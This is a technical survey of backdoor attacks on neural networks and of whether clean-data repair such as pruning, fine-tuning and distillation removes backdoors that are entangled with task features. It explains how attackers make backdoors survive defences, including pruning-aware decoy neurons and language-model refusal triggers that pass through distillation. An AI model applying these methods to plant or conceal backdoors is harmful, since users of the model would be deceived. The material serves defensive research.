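# Backdoors entangled with the features a model needs for its task

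## Backdoors, latent features and why clean data might remove them

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of American road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. The backdoor remained after further training on Swedish signs, and the retrained network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

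Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker usually cannot build a backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one, because the customer fixes the number and size of the layers. The trigger detector has to be in the same set of weights as the road-sign classifier. How separate the two are within the network has to be determined by experiment, and the attacker can influence it. Some attackers deliberately make the backdoor overlap with the features the model uses for its ordinary task, hoping that nobody can remove the backdoor without damaging those features. This overlap is called entanglement.

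Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output (for an image classifier, a target class). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants a high attack success rate, and also high clean accuracy so that the model passes the customer's tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (very small photographs). Most percentages reported in this field come from the small models used on such datasets.

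A high attack success rate does not prove that the model is responding to the specific trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained language models to refuse any request ending in "tq". Their Qwen2.5 models refused 99.5% of such requests, but they also refused 99% of requests ending in some other two-letter string, so they had learned something closer to refusing any request with an odd ending.

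### Two kinds of attacker

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, divides attackers by what they can control. A data-poisoning attacker can alter only part of the training data, and the altered share is called the poisoning rate. Typically this attacker adds the trigger to a few images and changes their labels to the target class, and someone else then trains on the result. Anyone who gathers training data from sources they do not control is exposed to this attack. The other kind of attacker controls training itself, and so chooses the objective as well as the data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) even allows this attacker to set the weights by hand. People who download finished models are at risk from this second kind of attacker.

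How easily an attacker can create entanglement depends a good deal on their access. An attacker who controls training can write the overlap into the objective, for instance by penalizing differences between the network's internal representations of triggered and clean inputs. An attacker who can only poison the data has to create the overlap through the examples, which is harder but still possible. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put the trigger on a set of images but left some of them with their correct labels. Because the trigger alone doesn't determine the label in such data, the model has to use the rest of the image as well.

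### Representations and directions

A neural network processes an input through layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. For a given input, the activations of one layer form a vector, which is the input's latent representation at that layer. Most work on backdoors looks at the layer just before the output. Qi and colleagues accordingly split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the image into its latent representation, and a last linear layer, which scores each class by multiplying the vector's entries by fixed weights and adding the results. Since the scores depend on the image only through this vector, a trigger can affect the answer only by changing the vector.

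A direction is a line along which representations can move. One can find a trigger's direction by taking the average representation of a batch of images with the trigger and subtracting their average representation without it. If the trigger shifts every image in roughly the same way, this difference captures the shift. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on seven attacks by subtracting the direction while the model was running. In more than half of their combinations of attack, data set and network, the model's accuracy on triggered images was then within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean ones. The effect depended on the layer. For an attack that slightly warps the whole image, subtraction did little in the two earliest layers they tried and worked best in the next one.

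Editing the weights can also remove the direction permanently. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, changed the weights of 33 backdoored image models so that no layer could add anything along the trigger's direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. In these models, the ordinary task hardly needed the direction that the backdoor used. The experiment is a diagnosis and not a defence, because finding the direction requires the trigger, which a defender normally does not have.

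A defender who tests only the original trigger may stop repairing a model too early. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe the backdoor as a region of the latent space that many different input patterns can reach. They repaired models until the original trigger worked no better than chance, then searched for other patterns that pushed representations along the original backdoor direction. Some of these patterns succeeded more than 90% of the time, so a low attack success rate for the original trigger doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

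Triggered inputs can often be identified from their latent representations. Among training examples with the target label, the poisoned and clean ones tend to form two distinct clusters, while every other class forms one. This property is called latent separability, and a family of defences relies on it by looking for a class with two clusters and discarding the suspicious one. Qi and colleagues give two compatible explanations. The first is that the model learns an exaggerated signal for the trigger, because the trigger has to outweigh all the evidence in the image for its true class. The second is that the model may be learning two unrelated tasks, with a shortcut for poisoned images that uses nothing from the ordinary task. Both explanations suggest that an entangled backdoor would be harder to detect, because entanglement removes both the exaggerated signal and the independence of the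 two tasks.

### Repair with clean data

Someone who receives a suspect model rarely has examples of the trigger, but usually has some data known to be clean. Abad and colleagues describe access to such a trusted, trigger-free dataset as a standard assumption in the literature. Defenders mainly use this data for pruning, fine-tuning or distillation, and each method assumes something different about where in the model the backdoor is.

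Pruning means deleting neurons. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit. The method relies on the backdoor occupying neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, as early experiments had suggested.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small clean data set. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which is how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. A weight that carries signals from a silent neuron has no effect on the error, so its gradient is zero and it does not change. Fine-tuning can therefore affect a backdoor only if the backdoor's weights are in use on clean inputs. Pruning works in roughly the opposite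 case, so Liu and colleagues combined the two, pruning first and then fine-tuning what remained, and called the combination fine-pruning.

Later tests of fine-pruning gave mixed results. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested it against six attacks, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. After fine-pruning, the attacks had an average success rate of 19.57% on CIFAR-10 and 65.36% on a set of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, three of the attacks fell below 1%, but the plain patch trigger from *BadNets* still worked every time. Clean-data repair can therefore fail even on a backdoor that was not deliberately entangled with task features, so a high attack success rate after repair is not by itself a sign of entanglement.

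Distillation leaves the suspect model (the teacher) unchanged and trains a new one (the student) to imitate its outputs on clean inputs. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), which presents a label-free method for image classifiers, relies on the assumption that clean images do not evoke the teacher's trigger behaviour, so the student never sees it and cannot copy it. On this account, distillation can remove a backdoor located anywhere in the teacher, as long as the backdoor does not show in the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) agrees that distillation erases artificial triggers, because clean data do not contain them, but makes an exception for triggers that occur naturally.

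In language models, distillation on clean data has only partly kept backdoors from passing to the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), teachers with standard backdoors obeyed the trigger about 20% of the time, and students distilled on clean data did so less than 6% of the time. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found that the result depends on what the student imitates. Their teachers refused nearly every request that contained a trigger made of common words. Students trained on text written by the teacher inherited almost none of this behavior. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word inherited much more and refused up to 85.5% of triggered requests, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor. The full probabilities evidently carry traces of the backdoor that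 the written text does not. The training data must also be free of triggered examples. When Sumit and colleagues included 150 triggered prompts in a set of 3,000, each answered with the refusal, small Llama and Gemma models learned the backdoor from those examples without any teacher.

Backdoor defences can lower a model's clean accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight defences to backdoored models and to twins trained by the same recipe but without a working backdoor. Seven of the eight also lowered the twins' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the twins. The loss also depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. An attacker entangles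 a backdoor with useful features so that removing it will reduce accuracy. A drop in accuracy after repair is evidence that this worked only if it is larger than the drop the same repair causes in a model without a backdoor.

### Three things that can overlap

Researchers use "entangled" for at least three different situations.

In the simplest form of entanglement, triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons, so a defender who looks for neurons that only the trigger activates will not find any.

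When representations overlap, triggered inputs lie among clean inputs in the latent space, usually those of the target class, because the model must output that class. Inputs can share neurons without overlapping in this way, since the same neurons can be active at very different strengths for two inputs, which puts their vectors far apart. A clustering defence would then easily separate the triggered inputs from the clean ones, even though pruning could not.

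Gradients for the clean task and the backdoor overlap when the weight changes from clean training also strengthen or weaken the model's response to the trigger. The response gets stronger if the two tasks require similar weight changes and weaker if they require opposing ones. Without overlap, clean training can continue for a long time and leave the backdoor unchanged.

An attack can have one of these properties and lack the others, and a result about neurons is not automatically a result about gradients.

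### An example with two features

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much depends on the kind of overlap. Suppose the latent representation has just two entries, f1 and f2, and the model computes the score

w1 f1 + w2 f2, with w1 = w2 = 2.

The model predicts the target class when the score is positive. Clean inputs of the target class have f1 = +1, all other clean inputs have f1 = −1, and f2 is 0 for all clean inputs. In case A, the attacker's trigger sets f2 to 3. In case B, it adds 2 to f1 and leaves f2 unchanged.

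| Input | f1 | f2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, target class | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Clean, another class | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Another class with trigger, case A | −1 | 3 | +4 |
| Another class with trigger, case B | +1 | 0 | +2 |

In Case A, the backdoor has its own feature, f2. The gradient for w2 is proportional to f2, which is zero on all clean data, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves w2 at 2. Fine-tuning can still raise w1, which increases the model's confidence in its clean answers, but the triggered score is 6 − w1 and stays positive until w1 has tripled. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for w1 has by then shrunk to about a fiftieth of its initial value, so a short round of fine-tuning will not remove the backdoor. Pruning removes it immediately, because f2 is inactive on clean inputs and is therefore pruned first, without changing any clean score. Distillation also works,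 because matching the clean scores doesn't require the student to put any weight on f2. A clustering defence would find the triggered inputs too, since they lie at (−1, 3), far from every clean input.

In case B, the triggered input has the representation (+1, 0), the same as a clean input from the target class, so no test on this layer can tell them apart. Deleting f1 removes the backdoor, but it also gives every input a score of 0, so the model can no longer do its task. Adjusting w1 doesn't help either, because every positive w1 classifies all the clean data correctly and still sends every triggered input to the target class. Any remedy would have to change how the earlier layers compute f1.

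An earlier layer may compute f1 as the ordinary evidence plus 2t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. This is case A again, one layer down. Clean data give the weight on t no gradient, and deleting t removes the backdoor without affecting clean performance. Two representations that coincide in the last layer may be computed separately in earlier layers, so anyone who claims entanglement needs to specify the layer.

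The harder possibility is that the trigger works through evidence the model uses for its task. Let f1 = a x1 + b x2, where x1 and x2 are two clues in the image, each +1 for the target class and −1 otherwise, and a = b = 0.5. The trigger adds 4 to x2. A triggered input from another class then has f1 = −a + 3b = +1, as case B requires, and the backdoor works as long as 3b is greater than a. Clean data now give b a gradient, but if the two clues always agree on clean data, a and b get the same gradient and rise together, so the backdoor stays.

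If x2 is sometimes wrong on clean images and x1 never is, training comes to favour x1. The backdoor stops working once a is more than three times b, with no loss of clean accuracy.

### Two rival predictions

The literature contains opposite predictions about how entanglement affects repair, corresponding to the two outcomes of that last variant. One prediction is that entanglement helps the defender. Liu and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning doesn't remove a backdoor in silent neurons because no clean gradient reaches it, and that an attacker who moves the backdoor into neurons the task uses, to escape pruning, loses this protection. If they are right, fine-tuning should weaken an entangled backdoor more than a plain one, with little loss of clean accuracy.

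The other prediction is that the backdoor survives because the task depends on the same weights. Clean gradients reach the shared weights, but the clean task needs those weights to stay roughly as they are. The attack success rate should then stay high under fine-tuning and fall only when clean accuracy also falls, by more than it would in a model that had the same treatment but never had a backdoor. Liu and colleagues also saw this possibility. They noted that the attacker picks the starting point for fine-tuning, and so needs one near a set of weights where the error on clean data is at a local minimum and the backdoor still works. They could not rule out that such starting points exist.

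They did see a limit to how well a task can preserve a backdoor. A defender can add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and enough noise must erase the backdoor, because the defender is then training a new model from scratch. They left open how much noise this takes. That amount determines whether repairing the model takes less compute than starting again.

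## The pruning-aware attack of 2018

The belief that a backdoor has its own neurons comes from the road-sign network with the sticker. Gu and colleagues averaged the activation of each neuron in its last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan an image for visual patterns) over clean signs and over signs with a trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger made no difference to the rest. The attack clearly used these groups, because multiplying the weights leading into them by 20 lowered the accuracy of the version retrained on Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean ones. Gu and colleagues suggested that defenders look for parts of a network that never become active during testing.

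### Pruning the dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the road-sign attack, found the same pattern in a face recognizer and a speech recognizer. All three networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's total input is negative. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when it outputs only zero for an input to the network.

The face network recognized 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The speech network recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The road-sign attack had no target class, so a sticky note only had to make the network misclassify the sign as any other type.

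Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with the neurons least active on clean data. The first neurons they removed were dormant on every input, so removing them changed nothing. Next they removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate dropped sharply once they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer. Further pruning removed neurons the network needed for its task, and clean accuracy began to fall.

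A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see the attack success rate fall, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

### Moving the backdoor into shared neurons

An attacker who controls training doesn't have to put the backdoor in a network's spare, dormant neurons. In what Liu and colleagues call the pruning-aware attack, the attacker fits the ordinary task and the backdoor into the same small set of neurons and leaves the rest dormant on clean inputs, as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will delete only decoys in the early rounds, which doesn't affect the backdoor. The decoys also have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the tampering.

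In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were now dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the same remaining neurons. About 3% of the neurons were active in the road-sign network and 15% in the speech network.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the same neurons could serve both the main task and the backdoor. The trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or it might activate them more strongly or more weakly than clean inputs do, since a ReLU output can be any non-negative number. In both cases, triggered inputs could still form a distinct cluster, but average activations can't show whether they did.

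Pruning was nearly useless against this attack. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% when the attack success rate began to drop. In the speech network, the two fell together, and reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% previously. In the road-sign network, the attack success rate stayed high while accuracy fell. The drawbacks for the attacker were small. The attack lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point for faces and speech, though the road-sign network lost 2.9 points of accuracy and its attack success rate was about nine points lower.

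### Whether fine-tuning reaches a shared backdoor

Liu and colleagues reasoned that sharing neurons exposes a backdoor to clean gradients. If so, fine-tuning alone should do little to an ordinary backdoor and much more to a shared one. We can test this against their results in the table, which gives attack success rates in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
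|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8 (97.4) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.7) |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 (99.0) | 43.5 (99.0) | 2.0 (98.8) |
| Speech | Shared | 78.0 (98.8) | 52.0 (98.8) | 0.0 (98.6) |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1 (84.9) | 92.1 (85.7) | 28.8 (87.3) |
| Road signs | Shared | 89.9 (82.0) | 41.9 (87.2) | 36.6 (87.4) |

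Only the road signs fit the prediction. Fine-tuning hardly touched the ordinary backdoor there and more than halved the success of the shared one.

The speech results show the opposite, with the shared backdoor surviving fine-tuning slightly better. The test set had 1,684 recordings, so the 8.5-point gap is probably not sampling error, but Liu and colleagues report only one figure for each case, and another training run might have given a different result.

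The face results fit this explanation less well. Fine-tuning should have left the ordinary face backdoor nearly intact, because its neurons were dormant on clean images, but the backdoor disappeared. Perhaps fine-tuning changed earlier layers, which process clean faces and also feed the backdoor neurons. Or it may have strengthened the evidence for each person's real identity enough to outweigh the trigger. Fine-tuning can evidently remove a backdoor even when its neurons in one layer are dormant on clean images.

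Even the road-sign result may have an explanation that doesn't involve shared neurons. The network with the shared backdoor started at 82.0% accuracy and gained 5.2 points from fine-tuning, while the network with the ordinary backdoor gained 0.8. The first network was probably less fully trained on the clean task, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct and may have moved all the weights further. Accuracy can rise after repair simply because a model hadn't finished training, and Xu and colleagues later isolated a similar effect in *BackdoorBench*, where three attacks use a training schedule that never reduces the size of the training steps. For one of the three, fine-tuning defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points in twins without a working backdoor. With a normal schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

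### Fine-pruning and the choice of strategy

Liu and colleagues meant fine-pruning to work whether or not a backdoor shares neurons with the model's main task. If it does, pruning should delete only decoy neurons, and fine-tuning should then remove the backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 2% or less for face and speech recognition, and clean accuracy never dropped by more than 0.2 percentage points.

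The attack success rates of 28.8% and 36.6% left on road signs after fine-pruning overstate the backdoor's remaining effect, because any mistake on a sign with a sticker counts as a success for this attack, and stickers also cause mistakes in networks without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' road-sign network without a backdoor was right on 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, which would be an attack success rate of 9% under Liu and colleagues' formula. The backdoor probably still accounts for most of the 28.8% and 36.6%.

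One result doesn't fit the account of decoys. On the shared speech backdoor, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 52%, while pruning before fine-tuning reduced it to zero. Removing only decoys, which play no part in the backdoor, shouldn't make that much difference. Liu and colleagues write that the two defences work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, which is true of faces and roughly true of road signs, but not of speech. Most likely, pruning removed some of the shared neurons as well as the decoys, and fine-tuning then repaired the damage to the task without restoring the backdoor, since nothing in that training required it.

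Liu and colleagues also treated the choice of methods as a game. They defined the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, both as fractions, and the attacker's utility as the negative of that. For speech, the defender's utilities were:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary backdoor | Shared backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

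Fine-pruning is better for the defender against either backdoor. An attacker who expects it should choose the ordinary backdoor, which leaves the defender with the lower score, 0.968. Entanglement therefore gained the attacker nothing against fine-pruning in the speech network. For road signs, by the same formula, fine-pruning scores 0.585 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.508 against the shared one, so the attacker does better by sharing neurons. The game supports fine-pruning over fine-tuning, but with one figure per case, the differences between the backdoors are too small to show which one an attacker should prefer.

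### Later tests of the dormant-neuron assumption

Liu and colleagues warned that they had studied only convolutional networks with ReLU activations and couldn't be sure that the defence would work on other designs. Even for those networks, the finding did not always hold. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020), co-written by one of the inventors of fine-pruning, pointed out that it rested on networks trained with a single group of settings. Veldanda and Garg varied the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and other settings, and found backdoored networks in which clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons, although nobody had designed them that way. Fine-pruning one such network, which again used the sunglasses trigger, lowered the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

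This counts against the argument from gradients, because clean data reached the shared neurons and the backdoor still survived. In *NNoculation* (2020), Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, a larger team that included all three of the original authors, reported the same problem in several networks. Pruning the shared neurons, they wrote, caused large losses of clean accuracy that retraining could not recover. Their tests include a sunglasses network with the same starting scores as the one that had resisted fine-pruning. This time fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 30.12%, but clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 0.7 in the earlier test. One would expect this if the task and the backdoor depend on the same weights. But neither paper put a network without a backdoor through the same repair, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was due to shared weights.

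Veldanda and colleagues skipped pruning and got a better trade-off between weakening the attack and preserving accuracy. They retrained the network on clean images with random noise added, using the highest learning rate that kept the drop in accuracy within a set limit. The sunglasses attack then succeeded 35.22% of the time, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

Newer kinds of network tolerate less pruning. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) presents a backdoor for vision transformers, which are image models built around attention. Its backdoor neurons are active on clean images. Fine-pruning with the usual limit of about four points had to stop after removing 3.49% of the neurons eligible for pruning, whereas the 2018 backdoors failed only after at least 68% of a layer was removed. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since the transformer figure covers all twelve blocks and the older one a single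 layer. Still, a defender who has to stop so early is unlikely to remove a backdoor unless its neurons are among the least active.

Data poisoning alone can have a similar effect. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which attacks networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. Pruning within a four-point limit left the attack unchanged in three of the cases tested, and the larger drops in other cases varied too much between runs to be reliable. The paper's explanation is that poisoning never changes the weights directly, so the model has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses. That can't be the whole reason, because Gu and colleagues also poisoned only the data and got dedicated neurons. The correct labels probably matter more, since they ensure that the trigger always appears with real features of the target class. The test left out fine-tuning,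 so it is evidence only against pruning, not fine-pruning.

In language models, the evidence for separate backdoor neurons is mixed. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) pruned models in several ways to test whether backdoors occupy a smaller part of the network than general abilities do. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the other main layers cut the success rate of a backdoor that switches off refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Similar pruning cut a backdoor that makes answers negative in tone from 46% to about 26%, with about the same loss of knowledge. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is localized and the tone backdoor is not, but the difference is modest at this level of pruning. It is clearer at 90% pruning, where knowledge fell to chance and the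 tone backdoor still succeeded 61% to 81% of the time. The study didn't select neurons by their inactivity on clean inputs, so it doesn't directly test the 2018 defence. Some attacks also still use dormant neurons, such as *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which plants backdoors in AI agents.

### Starting points near a backdoored minimum

Liu and colleagues could not rule out starting points from which fine-tuning would leave the backdoor in place. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) produced such starting points, networks whose backdoors kept success rates close to 100% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

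Ordinary backdoors can have the same advantage without special preparation. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove them. They drew a straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned weights and tested the network at points along it. At the fine-tuned weights, all the backdoors except the one from *BadNets* still worked well, but somewhat further along the line their success dropped sharply, with little harm to the clean task.

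Wei and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. Let L be the network's error at producing the attacker's output on triggered inputs, θ the original weights, d the change made by fine-tuning, and t the distance along the line, so that t = 1 is the fine-tuned network. If training has brought L to a minimum at θ, its slope there is zero, and for small changes

L(θ + td) − L(θ) ≈ ½ t² dᵀHd,

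where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ. The backdoor's error grows with the square of the distance, so it rises slowly at first, and going twice as far along the line raises it about four times as much. Wei and colleagues turned this into a repair method that pushes selected weights as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the error on clean data below a limit. Movement in a chosen direction is a different thing from the random noise that Liu and colleagues had proposed, but in these networks the weights had to go only a little further than ordinary fine-tuning had taken them.

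## A gradient analysis of fourteen attacks and twelve defences

Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor because it changes the weights too little, or because it changes them in a direction that doesn't affect the backdoor. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of the second kind of failure and tests 14 attacks against 12 defences. According to the theory, a backdoor that is well separated from the ordinary task survives training on clean data. In the experiments, however, the two backdoors that best resisted removal were the least separated.

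### The backdoor as a task learned first

The theory starts from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with three attacks: the *BadNets* patch; Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The training data contained both poisoned and clean images from the start, but the network learned the backdoor much sooner than the clean task. With the patch, the attack success rate was 100% after ten passes through the data (epochs), when clean accuracy was only 71%. Clean accuracy had reached 94% by epoch 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the backdoor as the first task the network learns and the clean task as the second.

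They checked this by separating the two stages, training a network on the poisoned data set for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack still worked every time. This is their only test of plain training on clean data, and it covers one attack.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar test and also saw the backdoor persist, but they kept 1% of the poisoned images in the second stage, which may have helped the backdoor survive. When they reversed the order and taught the clean task first, the network ended with similar scores, so the order of learning may matter less than the theory suggests.

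### Why clean training might leave a backdoor alone

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way. The neural tangent kernel approximation replaces this with a straight-line relationship: near some starting set of weights, the output changes in proportion to the change in each weight. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage, θ_c the weights after the clean stage, and x_b an input with the trigger. Then

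f(x_b, θ_c) ≈ f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

The gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The dot product multiplies each sensitivity by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The sum is zero when the gradient and the vector of weight changes are at right angles.

Zhang and colleagues' orthogonality condition is that the gradient for every triggered training input is at right angles to the total weight change during clean training. Their Theorem 3.4 follows in one step, because the last term is then zero. This gives f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b), so clean training leaves the backdoor's outputs unchanged. The theorem depends almost entirely on this condition, which amounts to assuming that clean training moves the weights only in directions that don't affect triggered inputs.

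Real training won't meet the condition exactly, so Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for the general case. The backdoor's squared error after the clean stage is at most twice its squared error before, plus twice the average squared change in the output on triggered inputs. That change is at most a constant times the overlap between the clean and triggered gradients. If the overlap is small, the error stays small and the backdoor survives.

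They also draw the opposite inference, that a large overlap means clean training will weaken the backdoor. This doesn't follow, because a high upper bound on the error allows a large error but doesn't require one. The bound also squares the change in output, which removes its sign, and the sign determines whether the change strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

A single small step of clean training shows why the sign matters. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's error, g_c the gradient of the clean error, α the angle between them and η the step size. Then

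change in the backdoor's error ≈ −η |g_b| |g_c| cos α.

Clean training lowers the backdoor's error, and so strengthens the backdoor, when the angle between the two tasks' gradients is below 90°. It leaves the error unchanged at 90° and raises it above 90°, which weakens the backdoor. Overlap can therefore protect a backdoor at least as well as separation does, provided that the angle is below 90°. *BadCLIP++* (2026) includes a bound of this kind for models that match images with text. Under this bound, a step of clean fine-tuning does not reduce the attack success rate when the gradients align and the learning rate is small enough.

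This analysis holds only as far as the straight-line approximation does. The approximation suits very wide networks whose weights stay close to a fixed starting point, and Zhang and colleagues' derivation assumes squared error. But their networks had ordinary widths and were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The weights probably also moved far during the clean stage, since accuracy rose from 71% to 94%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) adds that the account gives no bound on attack success. Limiting the average squared error doesn't limit how many triggered images end up in the target class.

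### Measuring orthogonality and linearity

To measure orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues ran batches of 1,024 clean and triggered images through a network, averaged the error gradient over each batch, and computed the angle between the two averages. Following earlier work on learning tasks in sequence, they count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal. This standard is generous, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34 and two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart. The measurement also compares two average gradients at one moment, whereas the theorem's condition concerns each triggered input separately and the whole weight change.

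After 100 epochs, the angles ranged from 78.8° for the *BadNets* patch to 43.0° for Composite, an attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features. The angle for a network with no backdoor was 42.3°. Every angle was below 90°, so by the one-step formula, clean training should have strengthened all these backdoors, and Composite the most if the gradients were similar in size.

The angle depends on the network as well as the attack. For the same patch, it was 59.7° in a network with four convolutional layers and 76.2° in one with eight. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smoother activation function, lowered the angle from 78.8° to 47.1°, and the attack still worked 99% to 100% of the time.

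The second property, linearity, describes how the network computes the backdoor's output. Triggers tend to produce very large activations, which keep ReLU neurons above zero. In that range, a neuron's output is proportional to its input. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single flat boundary in the network's internal space can then separate triggered inputs from the rest.

To score linearity, they estimated each neuron's contribution on poisoned images and kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer. They added random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, recorded how the inputs and outputs of each layer changed, and fitted a straight line to the changes. The score is the R² of this fit, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The patch attacks scored 0.99 or more, Composite scored 0.68, and a network without a backdoor scored 0.47.

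### Which defences failed

Zhang and colleagues stated ten hypotheses. The first five link each kind of defence to one of the two properties. Pruning and unlearning should work best on orthogonal attacks, and trigger inversion, clustering and weight analysis should work best on linear or well-separated ones. The other five predict that certain changes to an attack will lower its scores on these properties, and that the Composite attack, which scores low on both, will evade most defences.

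Four of the twelve defences, including the 2018 method, fine-pruning, remove backdoors. ANP prunes the neurons that react most to small changes in the weights. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in the image the activations are strong. SEAM makes the network forget what it has learned, then restores its performance on the ordinary task. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in percent, after each of the four.

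| Attack | Angle | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 78.8° | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Lira (invisible noise) | 72.8° | 60.4 | 100.0 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| SIG (striped overlay) | 72.2° | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| WaNet (warping) | 65.4° | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DFST (style filter) | 64.5° | 0.1 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Instagram (photo filter) | 62.4° | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
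| Reflection (mirrored image) | 61.0° | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
| Composite (ordinary features) | 43.0° | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

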